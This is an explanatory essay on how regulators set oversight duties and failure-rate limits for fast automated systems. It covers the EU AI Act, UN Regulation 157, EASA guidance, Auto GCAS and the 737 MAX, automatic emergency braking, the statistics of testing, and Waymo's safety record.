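The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is binding and carries penalties, but it leaves out many of the fastest machines. It excludes military systems, and its detailed requirements do not apply directly to cars or civil aircraft, although the EU must take those requirements into account when it writes future rules for them. The requirements do apply to "high-risk" systems, such as AI safety components in electricity supply and AI in medical devices that need outside assessment.

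Three articles matter most here:

- **Article 9** requires a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must identify foreseeable risks and remove or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. For what remains, it must add protective measures and give users information and training. It must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds".
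- **Article 14** requires a design that people can effectively oversee while the system is in use. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it safely, "as appropriate and proportionate".
- **Article 15** requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness may come from redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans.

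The provider chooses the thresholds under Article 9, and the Act sets no general failure rate. For most of the listed uses, including electricity supply, the provider assesses its own compliance before national authorities get involved. Independent bodies assess some products, including higher-risk medical devices. After the system goes on sale, the provider must collect performance data and use it in the risk process.

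The Act's original timetable applied these articles from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as electricity supply, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The current consolidated text of the Act shows which dates apply.

### A stop button for a machine that acts in milliseconds

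Article 14 lists the ability to intervene, or to press a "stop" button that halts the system in a safe state. Taken literally, this is something no person can do within milliseconds.

On a strict reading of the oversight duty, a system that nobody can stop in time is not under effective oversight, so its provider would have to slow it down, add an approval step or keep it off the market. This reading is somewhat persuasive, because a company should not be able to escape the duty by making its product faster.

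A more flexible reading applies the duty to the system's operation as a whole, so a person need not be able to reverse every output. The text gives this reading considerable support, because it requires oversight measures to fit the risks, the level of autonomy and the context, and allows the provider to build them into the system before sale. The strict reading would also, in some cases, increase the risk to health that the article aims to reduce. For example, an implanted defibrillator that used AI to detect a dangerous heart rhythm might have to act after the patient had lost consciousness, and could not safely wait for someone to approve each shock.

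The flexible reading seems the better one, but it does not make every stop button useful. The number of actions that get through before a stop is

actions before the stop = actions per second × seconds to notice and stop

If a hypothetical power-grid controller makes 20 switching decisions a second and its operator needs three seconds to press the stop button, 60 decisions take effect before it stops. That may be acceptable if the operator can undo them all. If one wrong decision could cut off a hospital, the stop button does little about that hazard, and the provider has to prevent it through design and fail-safe plans under Articles 9 and 15 of the EU AI Act.

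Stopping can also be dangerous. A grid controller that switches off while balancing supply and demand may cause the blackout the operator wanted to avoid. Halting "in a safe state", as the article puts it, therefore requires engineering work well before anyone presses the stop button.

### Cars that ask the driver to take over

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and similar roads while the driver does something else. It took effect in 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h in 2023. Many countries, including EU members, use it to approve vehicles before sale. Approval authorities and their technical services examine the manufacturer's safety documents and test the car on tracks and public roads.

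The regulation divides the work between driver and car according to how much time is available. When the system approaches the limits of what it can handle, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over, and keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a manoeuvre to stop, normally at least ten seconds after the request. It can begin the manoeuvre immediately if the system or the vehicle has a severe failure.

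Ten seconds is well above the 2.72-second average takeover time in the research Liang and colleagues review, though some drivers take longer. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 m in ten seconds and needs roughly another 160 m to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s², the usual upper limit for this manoeuvre. The car can plan that far ahead for a motorway exit, but often not for a sudden obstacle.

When a collision is imminent, the regulation does not rely on the driver at all. The car must brake or steer by itself. For a slower vehicle that cuts into the lane, the regulation gives a formula for when the car must avoid a crash:

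time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The time to collision is the gap between the vehicles divided by the closing speed. The duty applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

| Closing speed | System must avoid a crash if time to collision exceeds | Person with a 1.5 s delay and the same braking needs |
|---|---|---|
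| 10 m/s | 1.18 s | 2.33 s |
| 20 m/s | 2.02 s | 3.17 s |

An inspector can test a car against these numbers. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the regulation requires the car to avoid collisions that begin 1.2 to 2.3 seconds away, which a surprised driver would probably not avoid by braking. People can control such an event only beforehand, when they write the formula and approve the car. Afterwards, investigators can use a recorder that logs when the system was active, when it requested a takeover and when it began an emergency manoeuvre.

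The formula covers one well-defined event and would not help much with a fallen ladder or a police officer waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road. A newer UN regulation on automated driving systems takes a broader approach, partly because nobody can list every situation a fully automated car might encounter. The draft requires the manufacturer to operate a safety management system and present a structured safety case supported by test evidence. The manufacturer must also monitor its cars in service and report problems.

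A UN working party approved that draft in January 2026 and sent it for a vote in June. Regulation 157 took effect seven months after its vote, and on the same schedule the new regulation would apply from early 2027. There is a parallel text for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

### European guidance on AI in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how authority is divided between the person and the machine:

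| Level | Role of the AI | Role of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provides information or helps with a decision | Decides and acts |
| 2 | Works with the person, and may decide and act on some tasks | Monitors the AI and can override it |
| 3A | Decides and acts | Can step in, mainly when alerted |
| 3B | Decides and acts | Has no part in the individual decision |

EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers Levels 1 and 2. In it, EASA asks applicants to define the conditions in which the AI will operate, manage the quality of its training data, explain its output to users and show that it performs as intended. The guidance is not binding, but a company can use it to prepare for certification. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on proposed specifications that build on it.

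The levels, like the phrase "on the loop", describe a person's role but not whether the person has time to perform it. If TCAS used machine learning, its advice would fall under Level 1 because the pilot decides and acts. Yet the investigators of the Überlingen collision wanted pilots to follow that advice without delay.

A system like Auto GCAS that was built with machine learning for civil aircraft would probably belong in Level 3, because it would take control without the pilot's approval. The 2024 guidance does not yet cover such systems. Conventional software that acts just as fast needs no AI level and goes through ordinary aircraft certification.

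### Numbers, procedures and people with time

The rules differ most in whether an inspector could measure compliance:

| Rule | Who checks | Human control when nobody can intervene | Measurable target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon officials | Before: target, time and area limits | None published in the directive |
| UN expert report, not binding | Each state, for its own weapons | Before: operating limits and self-deactivation | None |
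| AI Act, Articles 9, 14 and 15 | Mostly the provider; independent bodies for some products | Before: design and fail-safe plans | The provider sets its own |
| Regulation 157 | Vehicle approval authorities | Before: approved emergency behaviour | Yes, for specific events |
| EASA guidance, not binding | EASA | Mostly unresolved, because Level 3 is not yet covered | The applicant proposes them |

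Regulation 157 can set numerical limits because the dangerous event can be described in terms of distance and speed. The US rule on automatic emergency braking does the same, and trading rules set price limits. An enemy who is trying to fool the weapon is much harder to describe in a formula, which helps explain why the Pentagon asks for realistic tests and senior approval. Such a process can also cover machines that nobody had thought of when the rule was written, but two review panels could follow it faithfully and accept very different levels of risk.

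Article 14 and EASA's first two levels depend most on a person having time to act. Regulation 157 gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over in ordinary handovers, but requires the car to stop itself if the driver does nothing. The Pentagon's directive relies on human supervision to exempt fast defences from senior review, even though an attack may be too fast for the supervisor to prevent the first mistake. In such cases the acceptable rate of mistakes matters more than the supervisor's authority, and the directive leaves others to set that rate.

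## How often a fast system may fail or act wrongly

When nobody can correct a machine in time, people have to decide beforehand how often it may go wrong. Aviation regulators tie the answer to severity: the worse a failure would be, the rarer it has to be. A minor failure barely affects the flight. A major one cuts safety margins or adds noticeably to the crew's work, a hazardous one may seriously injure or kill a few people, and a catastrophic one usually means losing the aircraft. FAA guidance sets the highest tolerable probability per flight hour, which depends on the kind of aircraft:

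| Failure | Light single-engine aircraft | Airliners |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |

The one-in-a-billion figure reflects the aim that no particular catastrophic failure should happen even once in the life of an aircraft type. Suppose airlines operate 1,000 aircraft of one type for 30 years, and each makes 1,500 two-hour flights a year. The fleet flies 90 million hours in total. If a given failure has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening per flight hour, there is about a 9% chance that the fleet will ever experience it. At one in ten million per hour, the airlines should expect nine such failures.

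Regulators also had to allow for the many ways an aircraft can fail. They started from a historical record of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed about a tenth of those accidents to the aircraft's own systems. They then divided the resulting rate of one per ten million hours among a hundred possible catastrophic failures, a number they admitted was arbitrary, which gave each failure a limit of one per billion hours. Light aircraft had a much worse record. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) quotes FAA guidance that puts it at about one fatal accident per 10,000 hours in restricted visibility. A tenth of that rate, divided among ten assumed failures, gives a limit of one per million hours. The limits therefore largely reflect the past safety record of each kind of aircraft.

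Outside aviation, engineers often count failures per demand, meaning per occasion when the system has to act. For the most critical computer-controlled systems, Bloomfield and Rushby put the typical requirement at less than one failure in a billion demands. No practical amount of testing could demonstrate that rate on its own. The unit matters for a safeguard such as Auto GCAS, which may go years without having to act. Its failure rate per hour can be tiny even if it fails in half of the emergencies it meets.

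### Why preventing collisions comes last

Auto GCAS has three requirements, and their order decides what happens when they conflict. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, gives the Air Force's version:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** It must leave pilots free to fly low, attack ground targets and hold close formation, and should act only when a ground collision requires it.
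3. **Prevent collisions.** It must manoeuvre the aircraft automatically to avoid the ground.

Preventing a crash is the purpose of a ground-avoidance system, but it comes last because a system that acts on bad information can cause one. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which documents open-source versions of the technology, gives the example of a system that inhibits itself when it cannot confirm the aircraft's orientation, because pulling up while upside down would fly the aircraft into the ground. The system also does nothing when it cannot confirm that a collision is imminent, because pilots switch off a system that keeps interrupting them.

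This ordering gives up some protection, but the results have been good. The system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, according to the latest official count, in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* by the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system. The Air Force had predicted that it would save 10 lives over the F-16's remaining service. Before the system entered service, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Shapiro.

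A count of saves leaves out any harm the system does, and it must be divided by flight hours to give a rate. A lack of flight-hour data once held back Auto GCAS itself. The programme had stalled in the 1990s, and when Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed it in 2003, the accident study on file didn't include flight hours. Mapes added them and found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground.

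### Limits for three kinds of error

LeClair, Stone and Winiecki wanted to bring Auto GCAS to light private aircraft. The FAA paid for their roadmap, but it is not FAA policy. It distinguishes three kinds of error and proposes a limit for each, adapted mostly from FAA guidance on TCAS:

| Error | What happens | Severity | Proposed limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unresolved collision | The system tries to avoid the ground and fails | Catastrophic | 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000) |
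| Induced risk | A faulty activation creates a danger where there was none | Hazardous | 10⁻⁴ near airports, 10⁻⁵ en route |
| Nuisance activation | The system works as designed, but nobody needed it | Minor | 10⁻³ en route |

The figure for nuisance activations is a goal for aircraft cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountainous terrain. An aircraft that flies continuously at 500 feet over mountains could have up to one nuisance activation every ten hours.

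The worst outcome has one of the loosest limits, a thousand times looser than the usual limit for a catastrophic failure in a light aircraft. LeClair and colleagues justify this by considering what would happen without the system. Ordinary limits assume that the flight was safe until something broke. When Auto GCAS activates for good reason, the aircraft is already about to hit the ground, so a system that saves it most of the time is better than none. This reasoning does not apply to a collision that the system causes, which kills people who were in no danger.

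The limit on unresolved collisions would hardly restrict anything, though, if it were taken literally as an hourly rate. *FlySafe Flyer Summer 2026* (2026), from the American safety group GAJSC, reports an estimated 0.52 fatal accidents from all causes per 100,000 hours of general aviation (mostly private flying) in the fiscal year to 24 August. A ground-avoidance system that failed in every emergency would still be well within the limit of one unresolved collision per 1,000 hours. The TCAS guidance uses the figure to limit how often the equipment may be out of action, which makes more sense.

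LeClair and colleagues also apply the number to each emergency, which is the more useful reading. If an average pilot, left alone at the moment of activation, would hit the ground one time in 1,000, the system has to fail less often than that. Beating the pilot is a reasonable minimum, but how strict it is depends on when the system activates, because a pilot with ten seconds left is much harder to beat than one with two.

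### The risk ratio

To decide whether a safeguard does more good than harm, engineers use the risk ratio:

risk ratio = risk of collision with the system / risk of collision without it

A ratio of zero means the system prevents every collision and causes none. A ratio of one means it makes no difference, and a ratio above one means it makes flying more dangerous. The formula in the roadmap divides the risk with the system by the risk without it, although a sentence just before the formula reverses the two.

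The upper half of the fraction includes collisions that the system was never designed to prevent, such as those that happen with the landing gear down if that disables it. It also includes unresolved and induced collisions. Suppose that without the system there would be 100 collisions, 10 of them out of its reach. It fails in 1.5% of the other 90, which adds 1.35, and it causes 2 new ones. The ratio is

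(10 + 1.35 + 2) / 100 ≈ 0.13

so the system removes about 87% of the risk. (These figures are only for illustration.)

Halving the failures in this example would prevent 0.7 more collisions, but nearly 0.9 more would occur if pilots switched the system off for 1% of their dangerous flying. Once a safeguard works well, reducing the nuisance activations that lead pilots to switch it off can therefore save more lives than making it better at avoiding the ground.

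The ratio counts every collision equally, whether the system failed to prevent it or caused it. LeClair and colleagues consider harm caused by the system "a completely different situation philosophically and from a regulatory perspective", and want it to be rarer than failures to prevent a collision. They therefore set a separate limit for it, but that limit is still fairly generous compared with how often light aircraft crash.

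*Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy Architecture* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that ground-collision avoidance could prevent up to 26% of fatal general aviation accidents. At the current accident rate, that is about 1.4 fatal accidents per million flight hours. The proposed limits would allow 10 cases of induced risk per million hours en route and 100 near airports. The system would cause more fatal accidents than it could prevent if more than about one in seven of the en-route cases, or one in seventy of those near airports, ended in a fatal crash.

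The limits therefore work only if pilots recover from nearly all the dangers the system creates. LeClair and colleagues think a well-warned pilot would probably recover in clear daylight, even at a fairly low altitude. In cloud, the pilot would first have to check other instruments to see whether the mountain was real. The limit is also looser near airports, which is odd because aircraft there are low and have less room to recover. The roadmap addresses this by suppressing most activations there.

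### Why most activations can be false

Even a system that rarely acts wrongly may act wrongly far more often than rightly, because real emergencies are so rare. Suppose a pilot faces a real ground-collision hazard once in 100,000 hours, and the system activates falsely once in 1,000 hours. Even if the system never misses a real hazard, over 100,000 hours there will be about 100 false activations and one real one, so only about 1% of activations will be real. For half of them to be real, false activations would have to be a hundred times rarer.

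The actual imbalance for private aircraft could be worse. If ground-collision avoidance can prevent 1.4 fatal accidents per million hours, a system that just met the nuisance goal of one in 1,000 would make about 700 unneeded interventions for each fatal accident it prevented. This ratio somewhat overstates the imbalance because it leaves out needed interventions in emergencies that would not have been fatal.

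Other safety improvements add to the problem because they remove real hazards without reducing false activations. In *Close Calls*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Viola (2026) credits installed and portable terrain displays with cutting the rate of fatal flights into terrain in general aviation by about 80%.

A high share of false activations is tolerable if each one is harmless, as when a smoke alarm goes off over burnt toast. LeClair and colleagues therefore count an activation as a nuisance only if the pilot can safely ignore it. An activation that requires the pilot to step in quickly to prevent a crash counts as induced risk, which has a stricter limit.

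The number of false activations depends largely on how long the system waits before acting. Military test crews use a measure called the time safety margin, which is roughly how long a pilot has left to start a recovery. They regard more than 8 seconds as low risk and less than 2.5 seconds as high risk. Below 1.5 seconds, they require a well-tested automatic recovery. For a disoriented civilian pilot, LeClair and colleagues consider activation at 4 to 10 seconds acceptable.

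The existing standard for terrain warnings allows much earlier alerts. Researchers calculated that an aircraft descending at 2,000 feet per minute could get a warning with 31.5 seconds to spare without the standard treating it as a nuisance. At 250 feet per minute, the figure is more than two minutes. Every activation in their flight tests met this part of the standard, including those that the test pilots called a nuisance. A manufacturer could therefore meet it with a system that gives so many nuisance alerts that pilots would soon switch it off.

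### Strong protection and frequent interruptions

The FAA also paid the University of Tulsa to evaluate a NASA ground-avoidance system adapted for a Cessna 172, a common light aircraft. Hook and colleagues tested the system in 64,493 simulated flights over a partly mountainous area of southern California. They varied speed, bank angle, wind and other conditions, and had one autopilot fly the aircraft towards the ground until the safety system triggered a recovery by another.

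The aircraft hit the ground in 771 of the 49,804 simulations in which the system activated, about one in 65, for a protection rate of 98.45%. Most of the crashes were in the mountains, and many happened close to the speed at which the wings stop producing enough lift. Climbing turns succeeded 96.6% of the time to the left and 98.8% to the right, probably because the software predicted left turns less accurately.

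This is a strong result, though the simulation conditions were favorable to the system in some ways. The researchers had tuned its predictions to the same simulated aircraft and recovery autopilot, and they excluded flights that began in enough danger to trigger the system immediately. The 1.55% failure rate is also about 15 times the rate LeClair and colleagues suggest, which is one failure per 1,000 emergencies.

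Hook and colleagues looked for unneeded activations by replaying recorded position broadcasts from Cessna 172s flying around Van Nuys, near Los Angeles, in early 2021. The recordings covered 8,241 flight segments and 3,377 hours. The system would have activated 6,757 times, or about twice an hour, with at least one activation in 34% of the segments. Most activations came near runways, where normal flying involves descending toward the ground.

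The software already ignored hazards inside rectangles drawn around known runways. In one month's data, this raised the share of flights without an activation from 40% to 66%. Many of the remaining activations came just outside a rectangle, often as pilots practised touch-and-go landings, in which the aircraft lands and takes off again without stopping.

In the flight tests behind the certification roadmap, LeClair and colleagues found few nuisance activations from a related version of the NASA software, whether en route, at 500 feet or near airports. At the rate in the Tulsa replay, the 53 flights, totalling 61.3 hours, would have had more than 120 activations.

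Part of the gap may come from the recordings. Aircraft broadcast their position about once a second at best, and the researchers accepted recordings with up to 30 seconds between positions. They had to estimate the bank angle and ignore the wind. Some recordings showed an aircraft suddenly dropping almost to zero altitude, but these made up less than 1% of the runs. Small position errors probably mattered more, because they could make an aircraft on a runway appear to be outside its protected rectangle.

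Many of the Cessna pilots were training, whereas the flight tests used experienced crews who flew planned missions and judged for themselves whether an activation was a nuisance. The tests also used a different software version with a real autopilot and live sensors. Of the Cessna segments, 4% had five or more activations, often at the same point on repeated circuits. One Cessna pilot was practising emergency landings away from any recorded runway, and Hook and colleagues concluded that several of those activations were justified.

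These results leave some doubt about the system. In the Tulsa simulations, most recoveries cleared the ground by more than the software's 50-foot target, which suggests that it tends to act early. 61 hours are also far too few to check a goal of one nuisance activation per 1,000 hours, because a system that exactly met the goal would have about a 94% chance of producing none in that time. The two studies are compatible if the system works reasonably well en route but needs to handle runways better, particularly for student pilots.

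Suppressing activations over a wider area around each runway would help, but it would reduce protection during take-off and landing. If this left the system unable to prevent another 10 of the 100 collisions in the earlier example, the risk ratio would rise from 0.13 to 0.23. That would still be better than pilots switching the system off for a fifth of their dangerous flying, which would raise the ratio to 0.31.

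### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 are examples of induced risk. To meet requirements for handling near a stall, Boeing had added a function called MCAS that automatically lowered the aircraft's nose. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave a false high reading, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down when the aircraft was not stalling, and the crews could not regain control.

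Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure, one level below hazardous, partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise and counter it within seconds. A lower rating allows a higher failure rate and makes it easier to justify relying on one sensor, so the assumption about pilots helped lower the reliability required of the equipment. Bloomfield and Rushby count the MCAS failures among those that arise largely from how the parts of a system interact. A broken sensor is a fairly ordinary fault, but this one gave the software false readings and set off confusing cockpit warnings at the same time.

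Boeing's redesign compares two sensors, activates only once for each high reading, and leaves pilots enough control to overcome it by pulling back.

LeClair and colleagues conclude from the 737 MAX that developers must show how many collisions a system prevents and also run large numbers of simulations to look for collisions it could cause in otherwise safe flight. In their proposed design, the collision-avoidance software sends its commands through a separate autopilot, which moves the controls only at normal rates even if the software commands faster movement. A false command would then move the aircraft fairly gently, and the pilot could disconnect the system.

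These measures make a repeat of MCAS much less likely. But LeClair and colleagues already rate a false activation as major, and they rely on alerts and a pilot's timely response to keep it from becoming worse. The assumption that pilots will respond in time needs testing with ordinary private pilots. Terrain data needs as much care, because nearly all the serious faults in the early military systems came from terrain maps that were inaccurate, corrupted or incomplete.

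### Emergency braking in cars

American regulators use pass-or-fail tests for false activations in cars and set no limit on how many may occur per hour. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) requires all new light vehicles to have forward collision warnings and automatic emergency braking that also works for pedestrians, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). Cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead in tests at up to 62 mph.

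The standard also has two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, which can look like an obstacle to radar. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. Automatic braking must not add more than 0.25 g of deceleration in either test, which is about a quarter of what hard braking produces on a dry road. This limit reduces the risk of a rear-end collision with a following driver who has no reason to expect a stop.

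A car that passes the test has handled two known causes of false braking, but this does not show how often it will brake for a shadow, a bridge or a plastic bag. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, so if every vehicle braked falsely once in a million miles, there would be about three million false activations a year. Regulators would have to find such a problem through complaints and data from cars already on the road.

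Carmakers have until September 2029 to comply, and they may get longer. Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the Department of Transportation told a federal appeals court in March 2026 that it was preparing to propose a two-year extension, because parts of the standard are hard to meet. The carmakers' legal challenge is on hold in the meantime. If the department adopts the extension, the deadline will move to September 2031.

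## What testing and operating experience can show

Regulators can set a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but nobody can fly an aircraft long enough to confirm that it meets the limit. Even when every test succeeds, testing gives much weaker evidence of future safety than most people expect.

Imagine a system that has run for *n* hours without failing, and about which nobody knows anything else. If it fails at a constant rate λ, its chance of surviving any *t* hours is e^(−λt). The rate is unknown, so Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, average over all the possible rates, giving more weight to those that fit the clean record. If every rate was equally likely beforehand, the result is

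chance of another *t* hours without failure = *n* / (*n* + *t*)

When *t* equals *n*, the chance is one half, so a system that has worked for 1,000 hours has an even chance of working for the next 1,000.

Counting separate uses instead of hours gives nearly the same answer. If every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, the chance of *n* successes in a row is 1/(*n* + 1), and the chance of 2*n* in a row is 1/(2*n* + 1). After *n* successes, the chance of *n* more is therefore (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), which is two thirds after one success and 50.02% after a thousand.

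A billion hours is about 115,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that 1,000 copies running in parallel would need more than a century to complete that many hours, and that completing them without a failure would give only an even chance of another billion failure-free hours. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below the limit, testers would need about three times as long.

A target of one failure in 1,000 demands is more practical, since about 3,000 successes in a row give 95% confidence that the system meets it. But the tests have to reproduce real conditions in the right proportions, and someone has to judge every result correctly.

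Fixing the faults that testing finds improves reliability less and less as testing goes on. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control system in which the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the rest can take a very long time to appear. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

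As Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini explain in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022), Western aviation regulators ask for evidence that developers followed demanding practices, not for statistical proof that design faults in software are rare enough. The British nuclear regulator asks for good development and independent checks that include statistical testing, though usually for systems with less extreme targets.

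### What prior confidence adds

The even-chance result assumes complete ignorance, but engineers who have designed and checked a system usually know something about it. Conservative Bayesian inference makes use of that knowledge. The engineers state how confident they are that the system contains no dangerous faults, and the method assumes the worst about everything they have not stated.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 systems, 900 are fault-free, and each system is tested for *n* hours. In the worst case, 94% of those that pass will last another 5*n* hours. This happens when the 100 faulty systems fail about once in 2.7*n* hours, rarely enough that many pass the test but often enough that most of those fail later. Some 69 of them pass, and only 11 of those survive the next 5*n* hours, so 969 systems pass in total and 911 keep working. With no prior knowledge, the chance of a system lasting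 another 5*n* hours after passing would have been one in six.

Bishop and colleagues calculate how much prior confidence this reasoning needs:

| Future use, as a multiple of the failure-free record | Prior confidence needed to be 95% sure of no failure | Prior confidence needed to be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 93% | 99% |
| 5 times | 92% | 98% |
| Equal | 82% | 96% |
| One fifth | 50% | 86% |

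Bloomfield and Rushby use the method to draw conclusions about roughly the next 10*n* hours of operation from *n* hours of evidence, for a system that engineers are 95% confident is fault-free. Most of the resulting confidence comes from that prior belief, which already implies at most a 5% chance that the system will ever fail through a design fault. A test without failures reduces the worst-case chance of failure to about 1.3% over the next *n* hours, but only to 3.6% over the next 10*n*.

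The method is therefore only as reliable as the 95% figure, which a developer's track record cannot easily justify. Littlewood and Strigini show that after *n* successful projects out of *n*, someone with no other information should estimate the next one's chance of success as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, and even that assumes the new project resembles the old ones. Expensively checked software has also failed badly. Bishop and colleagues recall that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

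Strong prior confidence is most plausible for simple systems in controlled surroundings, such as driverless metro trains. It is much harder to justify for a car that relies on machine learning in city traffic. A car with a simple safety monitor still has to be tested as a whole, because how well the monitor works depends on the situations that particular car gets into.

### Expanding a fleet in steps

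A system's first users need good evidence that it will be safe for the next year, not proof that it will be safe for a billion hours. Bootstrapping here means gathering enough evidence to justify the next period of use, then using the experience from that period to justify longer or larger-scale use.

In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a new system will run for 100,000 hours in its first year. With strong prior confidence and the tenfold multiplier, 10,000 hours of testing are enough, which ten copies can complete in six weeks. If the first year passes without failure, its 100,000 hours can justify running the system for a million more, and so on.

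Bishop and colleagues apply the same idea to a small test fleet of cars. In their example, a decision maker is 80% confident that the cars would have no more than one accident in 100 million km, and wants a 90% chance of no accident during the trial. Each safe vehicle-month then justifies three more, so the trial can use one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. If all 13 vehicle-months are safe, they justify another 39, enough to run nine cars for just over four months. The calculation treats a very low accident rate as zero, so it works only for roughly the first 100 vehicle-months.

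A safe operating record covers less future time when the fleet is growing. If the record supports five times as much further operation, one safe year covers five more years for a fleet of constant size, but only about a year and a half for a fleet that starts from nothing and grows by the same number each year. After five safe years, the growing fleet's record covers another 7.2 years, or 5.8 if the manufacturer doubles production at that point.

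Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, objects that bootstrapping exposes early users to more risk. If every step allows a 5% chance of failure and covers ten times as many hours as the one before, the first group of users may face ten times the hourly risk of the second. He also rejects bootstrapping that starts from tests and experience alone, but accepts it when there is justified confidence beforehand.

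Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the early risk is higher but already acceptable, and that safe operation then lowers it. This is a good answer if the prior confidence is sound. It is less convincing for a car controlled by machine learning, because that confidence is in dispute and pedestrians share the early risk without having agreed to it.

A single accident caused by the system would invalidate the argument, because it would prove that the system was not fault-free. Operators can still benefit from finding and repairing the fault. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a model by Peter Bishop in which repairs substantially improve long-run safety, even when they are imperfect and the fleet keeps running. Bishop and colleagues caution that repairs to a machine-learning system may make its failure rate fluctuate without lowering it overall.

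### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around five American cities. Waymo estimates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance (0.67 per million miles instead of 3.77). It also estimates that they had 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone (about 3 in total instead of 58). Both comparisons include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

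The human figures involve some estimation. Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to allow for the estimated 32% of such crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo also weights the human figures towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and leaves out freeways. It cannot adjust for time of day, although crashes are more common late at night.

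An earlier study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, reached a similar result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles and reports 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall crash rate was 68% lower, ranging from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Together, these results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on the streets where they operate.

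Deaths are much harder to assess. American drivers have a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, or about three over Waymo's distance. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have about a 5% chance of having no fatal accidents over that distance and a 20% chance of having at most one. Even a record with none would only just meet the usual 95% standard for concluding that the fleet is safer, and a record with one would fall short. The national rate also includes country roads and freeways, so the rate for city streets alone could be somewhat different.

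Bishop and colleagues cite the standard calculation that a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than the average American driver. Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that Waymo, which was then giving about 50,000 rides a week, might need 20 years without a death to show this. Waymo has now driven almost 275 million miles, but its headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they do not establish a death rate.

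Prior confidence would shorten the test here too. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference to road testing. By this method, 69 million miles without a death would be enough for someone already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than the target, but few sceptics would start with that much confidence.

Matching the average driver may also be too low a target. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former chief executive of Volkswagen, who said that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, although all traffic there causes about 3,200. To show a rate below one fatal accident per billion miles, a fleet would need to drive about three billion miles without one, or eleven times Waymo's distance.

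The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, since many of the same kinds of crash cause both. It is weaker evidence about whether the software has a fault that causes trouble only once in several hundred million miles. Such a fault might not have shown up yet, and every car running the same software would share it.

### Which miles still count after an update

Waymo approves its software release by release, so the 271 million miles were not all driven by the software in its cars today. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system, and that users can regain full confidence only by running the changed software for a long time without trouble.

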